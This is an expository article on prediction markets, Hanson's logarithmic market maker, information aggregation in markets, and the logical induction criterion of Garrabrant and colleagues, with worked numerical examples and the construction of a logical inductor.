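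*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argued that supporters of prediction markets didn't need the claim Manski had refuted. It said that they care whether the price predicts the event well, and that Manski had offered no better way to combine what people know. That seems right as far as learning goes. The bound on log loss concerns the accuracy of the price, and it would be just as valuable if the price were not an average of anything. But the bound depends on how people bet, so Manski's traders are a problem for it too. Beygelzimer and colleagues noted that a Kelly bettor may even take money from better forecasters who bet unwisely, which makes the price less accurate.

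### A market maker with a limited loss

Ann can bet only if somebody takes the other side, and in a market with few traders there may be nobody to do so. The economist Robin Hanson therefore designed an *automated market maker*, a program that will trade with anyone at any time. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) calls the general method a *market scoring rule*. The best-known version of the program uses logarithms.

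Let q₁ be the number of shares the program has sold that pay if the event happens, and q₂ the number that pay if it doesn't. The operator chooses a positive number b. The program keeps track of a *cost function*,

C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

and charges each trader the amount by which her purchase raises C. The current price of a share in the event is

e^(q₁/b) ÷ (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

The prices of the two kinds of share always add up to $1, and each rises as people buy it.

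Suppose b is $100 and the program has sold nothing, so the price is 50 cents. Ann thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening, so she buys until the price reaches 80 cents, after which each share would cost more than she thinks it is worth. She gets 138.6 shares for $91.63, an average of 66 cents each. If the event happens, she gains $47, which is 100 × ln(0.8/0.5). If it doesn't, she loses the $91.63, which is 100 × ln(0.5/0.2). Either way, her result depends only on the factor by which she changed the market's probability for what happened.

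If Ben then trades until the price is 40 cents, the program settles with him by the same formula, using 80 cents as the starting price. If the event happens, Ben loses $69.31, and the program gains $22.31 in total from the two traders. It would have gained the same amount from one trader who moved the price from 50 to 40 cents, because the intermediate price cancels out. The program therefore loses most when the final price gives certainty to the correct outcome, and that loss is 100 × ln 2, or $69.31. With n possible outcomes that start at equal prices, the maximum loss is b × ln n.

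The operator can think of this loss as a fee for information. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) pointed out that a group costs no more than a single forecaster, because the program pays each person only for improving on the previous forecast. A larger b makes prices steadier, since traders need more money to move them, but it raises the maximum loss in proportion.

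The logarithmic rule also has the advantage that it alone leaves the price of B unchanged when someone bets on A and gets her money back if B doesn't happen. With many linked questions, however, exact prices can be very hard to compute. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) proves this even for bets that combine only two events.

### The same formula in online learning

Computer scientists already knew the market maker's price formula from *online learning*, in which a program divides weight among n advisers each day before receiving their scores for that day. The program's *regret* is the best adviser's total score minus its own. One standard method gives each adviser weight in proportion to e^(η × the adviser's total score so far), where the programmer chooses the learning rate η.

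The logarithmic market maker uses the same formula, with possible outcomes in place of advisers, numbers of shares sold in place of scores, and 1/b in place of η. When someone buys ten shares in an outcome, its price changes just as the program's trust in an adviser would if that adviser scored ten points. The best adviser's total corresponds to the most the market maker might have to pay out. If each trade is tiny, the program's own total corresponds to the money the market maker has collected, so the market maker's worst-case loss equals the program's regret. With larger trades the two differ, because the market maker raises its price during a trade, while the program has to set its trust beforehand. A small b corresponds to a program that learns fast, shifting its trust a lot after each new set of scores.

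Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, connected a class of market makers to the Follow the Regularized Leader family of algorithms. Such an algorithm picks the weights that maximise the score so far minus a penalty, which discourages putting all the weight on one adviser. A market maker's cost function corresponds to a particular penalty, and the penalty also limits how much the market maker can lose. *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (2010), by Jacob Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, develops the idea for markets in which the market maker sets prices by solving an optimisation problem.

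### When trading pools private information

Unlike Ann and Ben, who simply disagreed, traders often know different facts, and an ideal price would reflect all of them. *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2004) studies when this happens. In its model, each trader privately sees one bit, a 0 or a 1, and everyone starts from the same probabilities for the bits. In each round, the traders bid what they think a share is worth, and the price is the average bid. The traders then rule out any combination of bits that would have led to a different price.

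Suppose two traders each see one bit, all four combinations of bits are equally likely, and a share pays $1 if at least one bit is 1. The first trader sees a 0 and bids 50 cents. The second sees a 1 and bids $1. The price is the average of the bids, 75 cents, so the first trader can tell that the other bit is 1, because otherwise the price would have been 50 cents. In the next round both bid $1, which is what the share will pay.

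Now suppose the share pays $1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, a condition called *exclusive or*. Whichever bit a trader sees, there is a 50% chance that the other bit is different and the share pays. Both traders therefore bid 50 cents whatever they see, so neither learns anything from the price, and it stays at 50 cents forever. If they told each other their bits, they would know exactly what the share is worth.

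Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that the price is sure to reach the right value, whatever probabilities the traders start from, only if the share's payoff follows a weighted-sum rule. Each bit has a fixed weight, and the share pays exactly when the weights of the bits that are 1 add up to at least 1. "At least one bit is 1" fits this rule if each bit has weight 1, and a majority of three bits fits it if each has weight ½. Exclusive or of two bits does not fit, because each bit would need a weight of at least 1 to make the share pay on its own, and the share would then wrongly pay when both bits are 1. For shares that fit the rule, the price is right after at most as many rounds as there are bits.

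The deadlock depends on each bit being equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose instead that each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.6. A trader who sees a 1 now bids 40 cents, and one who sees a 0 bids 60. A price of 50 cents can arise only if the bits differ, so in the next round both traders bid $1. *Common knowledge equilibrium of Boolean securities in distributed information market* (2020) proves that the price of such shares reaches the true value when the bits are biased in ways like this.

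These traders always bid honestly and must trade. Real traders might bluff, or hold back what they know to profit from it later. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) allows for both, in one model with a market scoring rule and another where some people trade at random. A security is *separable* if traders can't get stuck on it as they do with exclusive or. They can get stuck if, under some shared starting probabilities, every trader always arrives at the same estimate, whatever she privately sees, although the true value may be different. If a security is separable, its price converges to the true value in every *equilibrium*, a situation in which no trader could gain by changing her strategy alone. If it isn't, then for some starting probabilities there is an equilibrium in which the price doesn't converge to the true value.

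The proof uses a hypothetical onlooker who knows the traders' strategies and watches the prices. Her probabilities form a martingale, so they converge. If they converged while she still thought two different values possible, separability would guarantee that some trader could expect to profit by correcting the price, and that this profit would not shrink to zero as trading went on. A trader who passed up such profits forever would not be playing their best strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

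Many ordinary securities are separable, including a share that pays in exactly one state of the world and a security whose value is the sum, maximum or median of the traders' private numbers. Ostrovsky only partly settled how strategic traders behave with a security like XOR (exclusive or) when the starting probabilities aren't perfectly balanced.

His guarantee also requires traders who can assign a definite probability to every event. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that markets in separable securities can fail to pool information if some traders have only vague probabilities and dislike that vagueness. The market maker's opening price can then influence how much information is pooled. An experiment with prediction markets confirmed both effects.

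In all these models, traders start with every fact they will ever have. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, let traders buy more information and found that markets in nearly all securities pool it once it is cheap enough. In the exclusive-or market, someone who pays to see both bits can make 50 cents on every share traded at 50 cents, and her trades will move the price. Traders can also acquire mathematical facts by computing them. If the two bits are digits of pi, a trader with enough time can work out both, so the price depends on how much computing the traders can do. The market behind logical induction admits every trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time.

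## The logical induction criterion

The prediction markets in the previous section pay out once an event has happened or failed to happen. In mathematics, the proof that would settle a bet may take centuries to find, and an undecidable sentence has none. Judging a reasoner by her losses therefore requires a way to value shares in open questions. Some losses must also be allowed, because a reasoner who is still learning mathematics will sometimes bet against someone who knows more.

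Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor dealt with both problems in a single definition in their 2016 paper. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) restates it more briefly, without the proofs.

### Prices, theorems and plausible worlds

A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of a formal language a price between $0 and $1. Prices are rational numbers, so a program can write them out exactly. P_n(φ) is the price of φ on day n. The definition doesn't require prices to be consistent with each other, so a market may price φ and not-φ at 90 cents each.

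Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. Most people know that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but they have to count when the sum has sixteen 1s. Recording a price each day separates what the reasoner already believes from what she could work out with more time.

A *deductive process* is a computable procedure that publishes a finite list of theorems each day and never removes one. In the standard example, the list on day n, written D_n, contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example would be an official database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner tries to assign reasonable probabilities to sentences before they appear on the list.

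A *world* marks every sentence as true or false. It is *plausible* on day n if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and marks everything in D_n as true. This is a weak requirement, because a plausible world can mark both "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is a 3" as true, or mark "1 + 1 = 2" as false, until the sentences in D_n rule that out.

The standard for plausibility is low so that a program can check it. Given finitely many sentences, a program can try every combination of true and false and find the ones that are still plausible, but no program can do the same for consistency with all of Peano arithmetic. With the standard deductive process, however, the worlds that stay plausible forever are exactly those consistent with the axioms.

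### Traders

A *trader* is a rule that places orders each day to buy and sell shares. The reasoner must accept every order at that day's prices. A trader starts with nothing and may go into debt.

One trader in the 2016 paper bets on basic arithmetic and against Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47. At that day's prices, its holdings are worth exactly what it paid, as they are after any trade. But if the arithmetic is right, it ends up 53 cents ahead if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 ahead if it is false.

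An order can also be a formula that depends on the prices up to and including that day's. A trader builds these formulas from prices and fixed fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing 1 by any number at least 1. These operations are all *continuous*, which means a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order.

For example, a trader might compare φ with not-not-φ, which always has the same truth value. If φ costs 40 cents and not-not-φ costs 50, the difference is a tenth of a dollar, so the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of not-not-φ for 5. The two holdings cancel out in every plausible world, leaving a profit of 1 cent. The trader doesn't need to know what φ is about or have an opinion on it, unlike Kelly bettors such as Ann and Ben, who need a probability for the event they bet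 on.

A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out its orders for day n in time that grows at most polynomially with n. For example, a trader limited to n³ steps gets 1,000 steps on day 10 and a billion on day 1,000, which it can use to look for patterns or rerun part of the deductive process. The reasoner's prices must also be computable, but without this time limit.

### What counts as exploitation

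A trader's *net worth* in a given world is its cash, plus $1 for every share it owns of a true sentence, minus $1 for every share it has sold of a true sentence. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten shares of another sentence, ψ (psi), at 30 cents each, for $5 in total.

| World | Value of φ shares | Value of ψ shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | $10 | $10 | $15 |
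| Only φ true | $10 | $0 | $5 |
| Only ψ true | $0 | $10 | $5 |
| Neither true | $0 | $0 | −$5 |

At first, all four cases are plausible. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the case where both are false is no longer plausible, and in each of the other three the shares are worth at least $5 more than they cost. This is true even if the axioms never settle either sentence. If the prices stay the same and the trader repeats its purchase every day, its guaranteed profit grows by $5 a day.

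A trader *exploits* a market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. In symbols, if T_i stands for what the trader gains and gives up on day i, and W(…) is the value of a set of holdings in the world W, then the set

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + T_n) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower limit and no upper limit.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the most the trader ever risks is $4.50, on day 9, when its nine shares are still worthless in some plausible world. On day 10 it holds ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10. It then gains another 50 cents from the market every day, without limit.

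A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. This means that if such a trader's possible losses against the market are limited, its possible gains are limited too. A market that meets the criterion is called a *logical inductor*, or Garrabrant inductor, over its deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any deductive process, a program can compute such a market.

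### Limited losses and unlimited profits

If a trader could count as exploiting a market while risking unlimited losses, no market would satisfy the criterion. Suppose φ is undecidable, and one trader buys a share of φ every day while another sells one every day. The buyer's gains grow without limit in a plausible world where φ is true unless the price rises quickly to $1, and the seller's do in one where φ is false unless the price falls quickly to $0. Since the price can't do both, at least one of them would exploit the market.

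Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that looks more careful. Suppose, using prices chosen here for illustration, that the price of φ keeps swinging between 40 and 50 cents. The trader buys ten shares at the low price and sells them at the high one, then does the same with a hundred shares, then with a thousand. It makes $1, then $10, then $100. But while it holds the thousand shares, it is $389 down in any plausible world where φ is false, and the next round will put almost ten times as much at risk. Because its possible losses keep growing this way, the trader doesn't exploit the market. A trader that never owns more than one share does exploit it, because it makes 10 cents a round forever and never risks more than 40 cents. The price of a logical inductor therefore can't keep swinging like this.

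The criterion ignores a trader that makes a sure profit once and then stops, because no computable reasoner could prevent all such profits. A trader can have any particular fact built into it. For every theorem, some trader buys one share on the first day and never trades again, and for every sentence that the axioms refute, some trader sells one. To deny all of them even a cent, the reasoner would have to price every theorem at $1 and every refutable sentence at $0 from the start. A program that did this would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

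The criterion allows a trader to make any finite profit. A logical inductor may price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for a million days and lose half a million dollars to a trader that buys one share a day, provided the price then approaches $1 quickly enough to keep the trader's total profit finite. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. A finite record of prices therefore cannot show whether a reasoner meets the criterion.

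### Limited time and continuous orders

A trader with unlimited time could exploit any computable market. It could calculate the price the reasoner is about to post, bet on a sentence whose truth depends on that price, and wait for each bet to settle before making the next.

Traders could be held to a limit other than polynomial time. If they all had to run in linear time (proportional to n), the reasoner would need less computation but would miss more patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly for convenience, since combining polynomial-time programs usually produces another polynomial-time program.

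Continuity ensures that the reasoner can always find a safe price. Suppose a discontinuous trader buys one share of a sentence whenever it costs less than 50 cents and sells one otherwise. No price stops this trader from trading. This is harmless for most sentences, but if the sentence is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, the trader profits at any price.

Suppose instead that the trader orders 10 × (0.5 − p) shares at a price of p dollars. It buys one share at 40 cents, sells one at 60, and does nothing at 50. If a trader buys at some prices and sells at others, and its order varies continuously with the price, then at some price in between it does neither. If a trader buys at every price, the reasoner can charge it $1 a share, and it can't make any money.

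Traders lose little by having to use continuous strategies. The trader that profits from price swings could buy a full share at 41 cents or less, nothing at 43 cents or more, and a fraction of a share in between. Garrabrant and colleagues compare continuity to seeing the prices with only finite precision.

### Why plausible worlds are the judge

Suppose a share were valued at zero until the deductive process published its sentence. The trader with ten shares each of φ and ψ would then stay $5 down forever if the axioms settled neither sentence. The reasoner could price both sentences at zero without penalty, even after a proof that at least one is true.

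Judging traders by the final truth would cause a different problem, because nobody can generally check whether a trader is within its budget using truths that are still unproven. Anyone can check on a given day whether it is within its budget in every plausible world. Suppose an endless series of theorems, each with a far longer proof than the last, are all priced at 50 cents. A trader that buys a share of a new one every day is certain to win in the end. But on any given day, there is a plausible world in which all its unproven shares are worthless, so its possible losses grow without limit as those shares accumulate. To exploit the market, it has to wait for each proof before buying the next share, which still earns it an unlimited profit, but more slowly.

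The criterion can also count profits that no trader ever collects, because it values a trader's shares in every plausible world. Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence falls towards zero, and a trader buys one share at 50 cents or less, one at 25 cents or less, one at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. The trader spends at most $1 in total. But there is always a plausible world in which the sentence is true and every share is worth $1, so the trader's net worth has no upper limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, even though its shares never pay out because the sentence is never decided.

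In this respect the criterion is stricter than de Finetti's, which forbids only sure losses. A reasoner can price an undecidable sentence at zero without being open to a Dutch book, because a trader who buys it might gain nothing. Logical induction also counts unlimited gains in some plausible worlds as exploitation, as long as the possible losses are limited.

In other respects, the logical induction criterion is much weaker than de Finetti's standard. De Finetti's bookie needs to win only a cent, once, and he can use logical facts that the reasoner doesn't know. Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker standard, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson later argued that any account of uncertainty about logic has to consider how long computations take. The logical induction criterion follows both suggestions by restricting the bookie's computing time and counting his winnings only if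 they grow without limit.

### The seventeen desiderata

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen *desiderata*, or desirable features, that people had proposed for reasoning about uncertain mathematics. They designed their algorithm to satisfy only the first and the twelfth, and they claim that the second through eleventh follow.

| | A good reasoner should … | Claimed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | have probabilities that a program can compute | Yes |
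| 2 | have coherent probabilities in the limit | Yes |
| 3 | be approximately coherent along the way | Yes |
| 4 | use the frequency of similar truths when she knows nothing better | Yes |
| 5 | be calibrated | Yes |
| 6 | avoid extreme probabilities without proof | Yes |
| 7 | give positive probability to all the axioms of a theory together, if the theory is consistent and a program can list them | Yes |
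| 8 | predict sequences about as well as any computable predictor, given enough time | Yes |
| 9 | have conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Yes |
| 10 | know what she knows | Yes |
| 11 | expect her future beliefs to be more accurate than her present ones | Yes |
| 12 | be safe from Dutch books in practice | Yes |
| 13 | approach certainty that all numbers have a property as she checks more and more of them | No |
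| 14 | run efficiently enough for practical use | No |
| 15 | direct her thinking to the questions that matter for a decision | No |
| 16 | give sensible answers about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false | Unclear |
| 17 | give a new theory credit for explaining old evidence | Unclear |

Number 13 conflicts with the first two, so no reasoner can satisfy all three. A logical inductor therefore never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, however many numbers it checks without finding one that encodes a proof of a contradiction.

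Number 16 concerns questions such as what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. In 1993, a mathematician might have replied that some elliptic curves (a kind of cubic equation) would lack a property called modularity. A logical inductor may give similar answers before the theorem is proved, but Garrabrant and colleagues have not proved that it will. The standard example for number 17 is the slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew about long before Einstein explained it. Logical inductors get better at finding patterns in old data, but they find new theories only by trying every efficient pattern-detector in turn.

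Ten desiderata from different authors follow from two others, which is evidence for the criterion. But most of the desiderata are informal, and how well a logical inductor meets them depends partly on how one makes them precise. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge "ample room to disagree", since some hold only in the long run or with errors that shrink slowly. In the 2017 version, they list only the first twelve and claim that logical inductors meet them all. Number 12 is the most doubtful of these if "in practice" means within a human lifetime, because a reasoner could lose money every day for a thousand years and still satisfy the criterion.

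## Building prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote an algorithm that turns any deductive process into a logical inductor, which proves that a program can meet the logical induction criterion. The algorithm has three parts. A *market maker* finds prices at which a given trader gains almost nothing. A *budgeter* stops a trader from losing more than a fixed sum. A *trading firm* merges all the efficient traders into one, so that the market maker faces only one trader.

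The market maker has a large advantage over that opponent because traders submit their orders as formulas, which lets it work out what they would buy and sell at any prices before posting its own. Hanson's market maker can't do this, and it risks a loss on every question. The market maker in logical induction loses less than $1 in total over infinitely many sentences and days.

### One sentence and two traders

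Suppose the market sells shares in only one sentence, φ, at a price of p dollars. One trader orders 0.8 − p shares, so it buys below 80 cents and sells above. Another orders 2 × (0.3 − p) shares, so it buys below 30 cents and sells above, and it reacts twice as strongly to the price. Together they order

(0.8 − p) + 2(0.3 − p) = 1.4 − 3p

shares. This is zero when p is 1.4 ÷ 3, or about 46.7 cents. At that price, one trader buys a third of a share and the other sells a third of a share. Whatever one of them gains, the other loses, so together they take nothing from the market maker, whether φ is true or false.

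Sometimes no price makes the orders cancel. If the traders order 1.2 − p and 2 × (1.1 − p) shares, they still want 0.4 of a share between them at $1, and the price can't go any higher. But together they can't profit at $1, because they pay 40 cents for their 0.4 of a share and get back 40 cents if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Similarly, they can't profit at $0 if they still want to sell, because they receive nothing for shares that may cost them money later.

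Garrabrant and colleagues cover all these cases with one rule for adjusting prices. Let T(p) be the number of shares that the traders order in total at price p, with sales counted as negative. The rule adds this number to the price and cuts off the result at 0 and 1:

fix(p) = max(0, min(1, p + T(p))).

A *fixed point* of the rule is a price that it leaves unchanged, and every fixed point is safe. The rule raises the price when traders are buying on balance, unless it is already $1, and lowers it when they are selling, unless it is already $0. So at a fixed point they trade nothing on balance, buy at $1, or sell at $0. The rule adds a number of shares to a number of dollars, which makes no economic sense, but it only has to move the price in the right direction.

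Applying the rule over and over may not lead to a safe price. In the first example, a starting price of 50 cents becomes 40 cents, then 60, then 20, and then alternates between $1 and $0 forever. The rule is still useful because it helps prove that a safe price exists.

### Many sentences at once

With one sentence, continuous orders are enough to guarantee a safe price, as the previous section showed. Several sentences are harder, because a trader's order for one can depend on the price of another. Suppose φ costs p and ψ costs q, and a trader orders q − p shares of φ and 1 − p − q shares of ψ. A market maker that corrected one price at a time could cycle forever. If ψ costs 80 cents, the market maker has to set φ to 80 cents to stop the trades in φ. It then has to lower ψ to 20 cents to stop the trades in ψ, which means lowering φ to 20 cents and raising ψ back to 80. The trader orders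 nothing if both prices are set to 50 cents together.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved around 1910, guarantees that such prices exist. Prices for two sentences correspond to a point in a square, prices for three to a point in a cube, and prices for k to a point in a k-dimensional cube. The theorem states that any continuous rule sending each point of the cube to a point of the cube leaves at least one point unmoved. The price adjustment rule is continuous because the traders' orders are, so the theorem applies to it. Forecasting researchers use similar fixed-point arguments to obtain calibrated forecasts.

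At the fixed point, the trader buys shares of a sentence only at $1 and sells them only at $0. It therefore can't gain on any sentence in any world, even an implausible one where φ and not-φ are both true. So the market maker can set prices without using any logic or theorems.

### Searching for the prices

Brouwer's theorem doesn't show where the fixed point is, and the fixed point may not be rational (a ratio of whole numbers). If a trader orders ½ − p² shares, for example, the only fixed point is 1/√2, or 70.7106… cents. Market prices have to be rational, so the market maker uses a close approximation. On day n, it accepts any prices at which the day's trades gain the trader at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world.

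At a price of 70 cents, the trader in this example buys a hundredth of a share and gains 0.3 cents if the sentence is true. This price is acceptable up to day 8, when the limit on the gain is about 0.39 cents. A price of 70.7 cents is acceptable up to day 14.

The market maker finds its prices by brute force, trying every possible list of fractional prices in turn and calculating what the trader would order at each. The orders involve only finitely many sentences, so the market maker can check every combination of true and false for them and find the trader's largest possible gain. It posts the first list that keeps this gain within the limit and sets the price of every sentence the trader doesn't trade to zero.

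The search always ends. The largest possible gain varies continuously with the prices and is at most zero at the fixed point, so it is below 2⁻ⁿ at all prices close enough to that point. Some of those prices are rational, since there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any real number.

If the market maker faces the same trader forever, the trader's total gain by day n is at most ½ + ¼ + … + 1/2ⁿ dollars. This is always less than $1, so the trader doesn't exploit the market.

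### Keeping each trader within a budget

Setting prices against the sum of all efficient traders' orders does not prevent an individual trader from exploiting the market. If one trader buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day and another sells one every day, their orders cancel at any price, so the market maker could leave the price at 50 cents forever. The buyer would then exploit the market, even though the two traders' combined profit would stay at zero because the seller loses whatever the buyer gains.

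If the seller had only $5, it would run out of money after ten sales. The buyer's order would then be the only one left, and the market maker would have to raise the price to within 2⁻ⁿ of $1. The budgeter ensures that losing traders run out of money in this way.

The budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number. Each day, it calculates two amounts for every plausible world. One is the money the trader has left, which is b plus the net worth of its earlier trades in that world. The other is what the trader would lose there on today's order. If the trader can't cover the loss in some plausible world, the budgeter shrinks the whole order until it can. In symbols, it multiplies the order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

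1 ÷ max(1, today's loss ÷ money left).

Suppose the trader from the previous section, which orders ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, has a budget of $4. It would lose $5 if both sentences were false, so the budgeter multiplies the order by four fifths and the trader buys eight shares of each. But if the deductive process has already published "φ or ψ", the budgeter excludes the world where both are false and does not change the order.

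Apart from whatever the traders work out for themselves, theorems from the deductive process affect prices only by changing how much the traders can afford.

The budgeter tests the trader's original orders, before any shrinking. If those orders would have lost the whole budget in some world that was plausible at the time, the budgeter stops the trader permanently, even if a later theorem rules that world out.

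The shrunken orders still depend continuously on the day's prices, so the market maker can handle them as before. A trader with a budget of b is never more than b dollars down in any plausible world. If its losses would always have stayed below b anyway, the budgeter doesn't change its orders. A trader that exploits a market has limited losses by definition, so with a large enough budget it makes the same trades and still exploits the market.

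### How losing traders lose their influence

To see how budgets affect prices, suppose the two traders from the one-sentence market each have a budget of $1. Every day they use the same formulas to bet on a new sentence, which the deductive process publishes as a theorem by the next day. For simplicity, assume the market maker finds the exact fixed point.

| Day | Price | Shares traded | Total gain of the 80-cent trader | Money left to the 30-cent trader |
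|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 cents | 0.333 | 17.8 cents | 82.2 cents |
| 5 | 46.7 cents | 0.333 | 88.9 cents | 11.1 cents |
| 6 | 55.2 cents | 0.248 | $1.00 | 0 |
| 7 | 80 cents | 0 | $1.00 | 0 |

The 30-cent trader loses 17.8 cents a day for five days. On the sixth day it can't cover another loss of that size, so the budgeter cuts its order roughly in half, the price rises, and the trader loses the rest of its money. On the seventh day only the 80-cent trader is left, and the market maker sets the price at which that trader stops trading. If other traders were willing to pay more than 80 cents, they would push the price higher.

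This resembles the market of Kelly bettors, where poor forecasters lose influence because they lose money. But a Kelly bettor's stake grows in proportion to her wealth, while the 80-cent trader's order stays the same however much it wins. A trader's influence grows with its winnings only if its formula makes it bet more.

### A firm that contains every trader

To merge all the efficient traders, the firm needs a list of them, but no program can tell in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard solution of listing every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, the firm runs the program in each pair for only as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program finishes in time and produces valid orders, the firm uses them. Otherwise, that trader does nothing that day. Every pair therefore gives an efficient trader,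 and the list includes all of them.

The firm also has no general way of telling how large a budget a trader needs, so it includes a copy of each trader with every budget: $1, $2, $3 and so on. It multiplies the orders of the copy of trader k with budget b by a weight of 2^(−k−b). The weights shrink faster than the budgets grow, which limits the firm's possible losses:

| Largest possible loss | Copy with $1 | Copy with $2 | Copy with $3 | All copies |
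|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 25 cents | 25 cents | 18.8 cents | $1.00 |
| Trader 2 | 12.5 cents | 12.5 cents | 9.4 cents | 50 cents |
| Trader 3 | 6.3 cents | 6.3 cents | 4.7 cents | 25 cents |

The final column sums to $2 across all the traders, so the firm can never be down more than $2 in any plausible world.

The firm combines infinitely many copies, but it can compute their total order in finite time. Trader k doesn't start trading until day k, so only the first n traders are active on day n. A program can calculate an upper limit on how much these traders could have lost so far. Budgets above that limit make no difference, so all the copies of a trader with larger budgets place the same order, and the firm adds their weights together.

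The firm isn't an efficient trader, because the number of worlds the budgeter has to check can grow exponentially. This doesn't matter, since the criterion's time limit doesn't apply to the program that sets the prices.

### The daily loop and the proof

The complete algorithm repeats two steps each day. The firm uses the theorems published so far and all earlier prices to write out its order as a formula. Then the market maker searches for prices at which this order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, and posts them. If LIA_n stands for the algorithm's prices on day n, then

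LIA_n = MarketMaker_n(TradingFirm_n(LIA_1, …, LIA_{n−1}), LIA_1, …, LIA_{n−1}).

On the first day there are no earlier prices, and only one trader is active. A program can carry out every step, so the prices are computable, as the definition of a market requires.

To prove that these prices satisfy the criterion, suppose that some efficient trader exploits them. It appears on the firm's list as trader k. It starts on day k, so it misses the trades of the first k − 1 days. This changes its net worth by only a limited amount, so it still exploits the market. If the budget b is large enough, the budgeter leaves the trader's orders unchanged.

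Choose any day n and any world plausible on that day. Let B be the net worth of this copy of the trader, before the firm applies its weight, and let F be the net worth of the whole firm. All the other copies together can't be more than $2 down, so

F ≥ 2^(−k−b) × B − 2.

If the trader exploits the market, B has no upper limit over all days and plausible worlds. The weight 2^(−k−b) is a fixed positive number, so F has no upper limit either. But the market maker keeps the firm's total gain below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

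The same inequality limits what each copy can gain. Since F is below 1, B must be below 3 × 2^(k+b). For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. For the hundredth with the same budget, it is about 10³² dollars. The traders may gain far less in practice, but the proof rules out only unlimited gains. The brute-force search also makes the algorithm far too slow to run.

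The proof works for any list that contains all the efficient traders, and the market maker may try fractions in any order. Different choices give different prices, so the algorithm doesn't determine one correct probability for Goldbach's conjecture on day 1,000. Traders near the top of the list have more weight, much as more likely hypotheses do in a Bayesian prior.

### Wentworth's converse

The algorithm simulates a market of traders, but other programs might satisfy the criterion in a completely different way. In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019), John Wentworth argued that the prices of every logical inductor are also the prices of some market containing all the efficient traders and one additional trader. He compared his aim to one in decision theory, where it is useful to know that maximising expected utility has certain attractive properties, but more useful to know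 that any method with those properties amounts to maximising expected utility.

The further trader takes the other side of every trade. Suppose a logical inductor prices φ at 60 cents, and the only other traders are the two from the one-sentence market. At 60 cents, their total order is 1.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.4, so they sell 0.4 of a share. If the further trader buys 0.4 of a share whatever the price, the total order becomes 1.8 − 3p, and the market clears at 60 cents.

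If the further trader had unlimited money, this would work for any prices, including ones that traders can exploit. Wentworth therefore gives the further trader a budget too. Its losses equal the other traders' gains, so if an efficient trader exploited the prices, those gains would be unlimited and the further trader would run out of money. If the other traders can gain only a limited amount in total, it can keep balancing their orders forever on a limited budget.

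The argument is straightforward for a single efficient trader, because a trader with limited losses that doesn't exploit the prices must also have limited gains. Wentworth extends it to infinitely many traders by requiring their total budget to be finite, but this isn't quite enough, because each trader's gains can be limited while their weighted sum is not. For example, if trader k could gain 4^k dollars and had weight 2^(−k), it would contribute 2^k dollars to the total, which grows without limit as k increases.

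We can repair the argument by dividing the weight of each budgeted copy by 1 plus the most that copy ever gains at the prices in question. The combined gains then can't exceed $1, and a finite budget is enough for the further trader. But there is no obvious way to compute these largest gains for an arbitrary logical inductor, so the repaired argument proves that a suitable market exists without showing how to run it.

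Suppose a market contains a copy of every efficient trader at every budget, each with a positive weight, and one more trader with a limited budget balances all their orders. Any trader's gains must come from the others, whose combined losses are limited. No efficient trader can therefore gain without limit while risking only a limited amount, so if a program can compute the market's prices, they satisfy the logical induction criterion.

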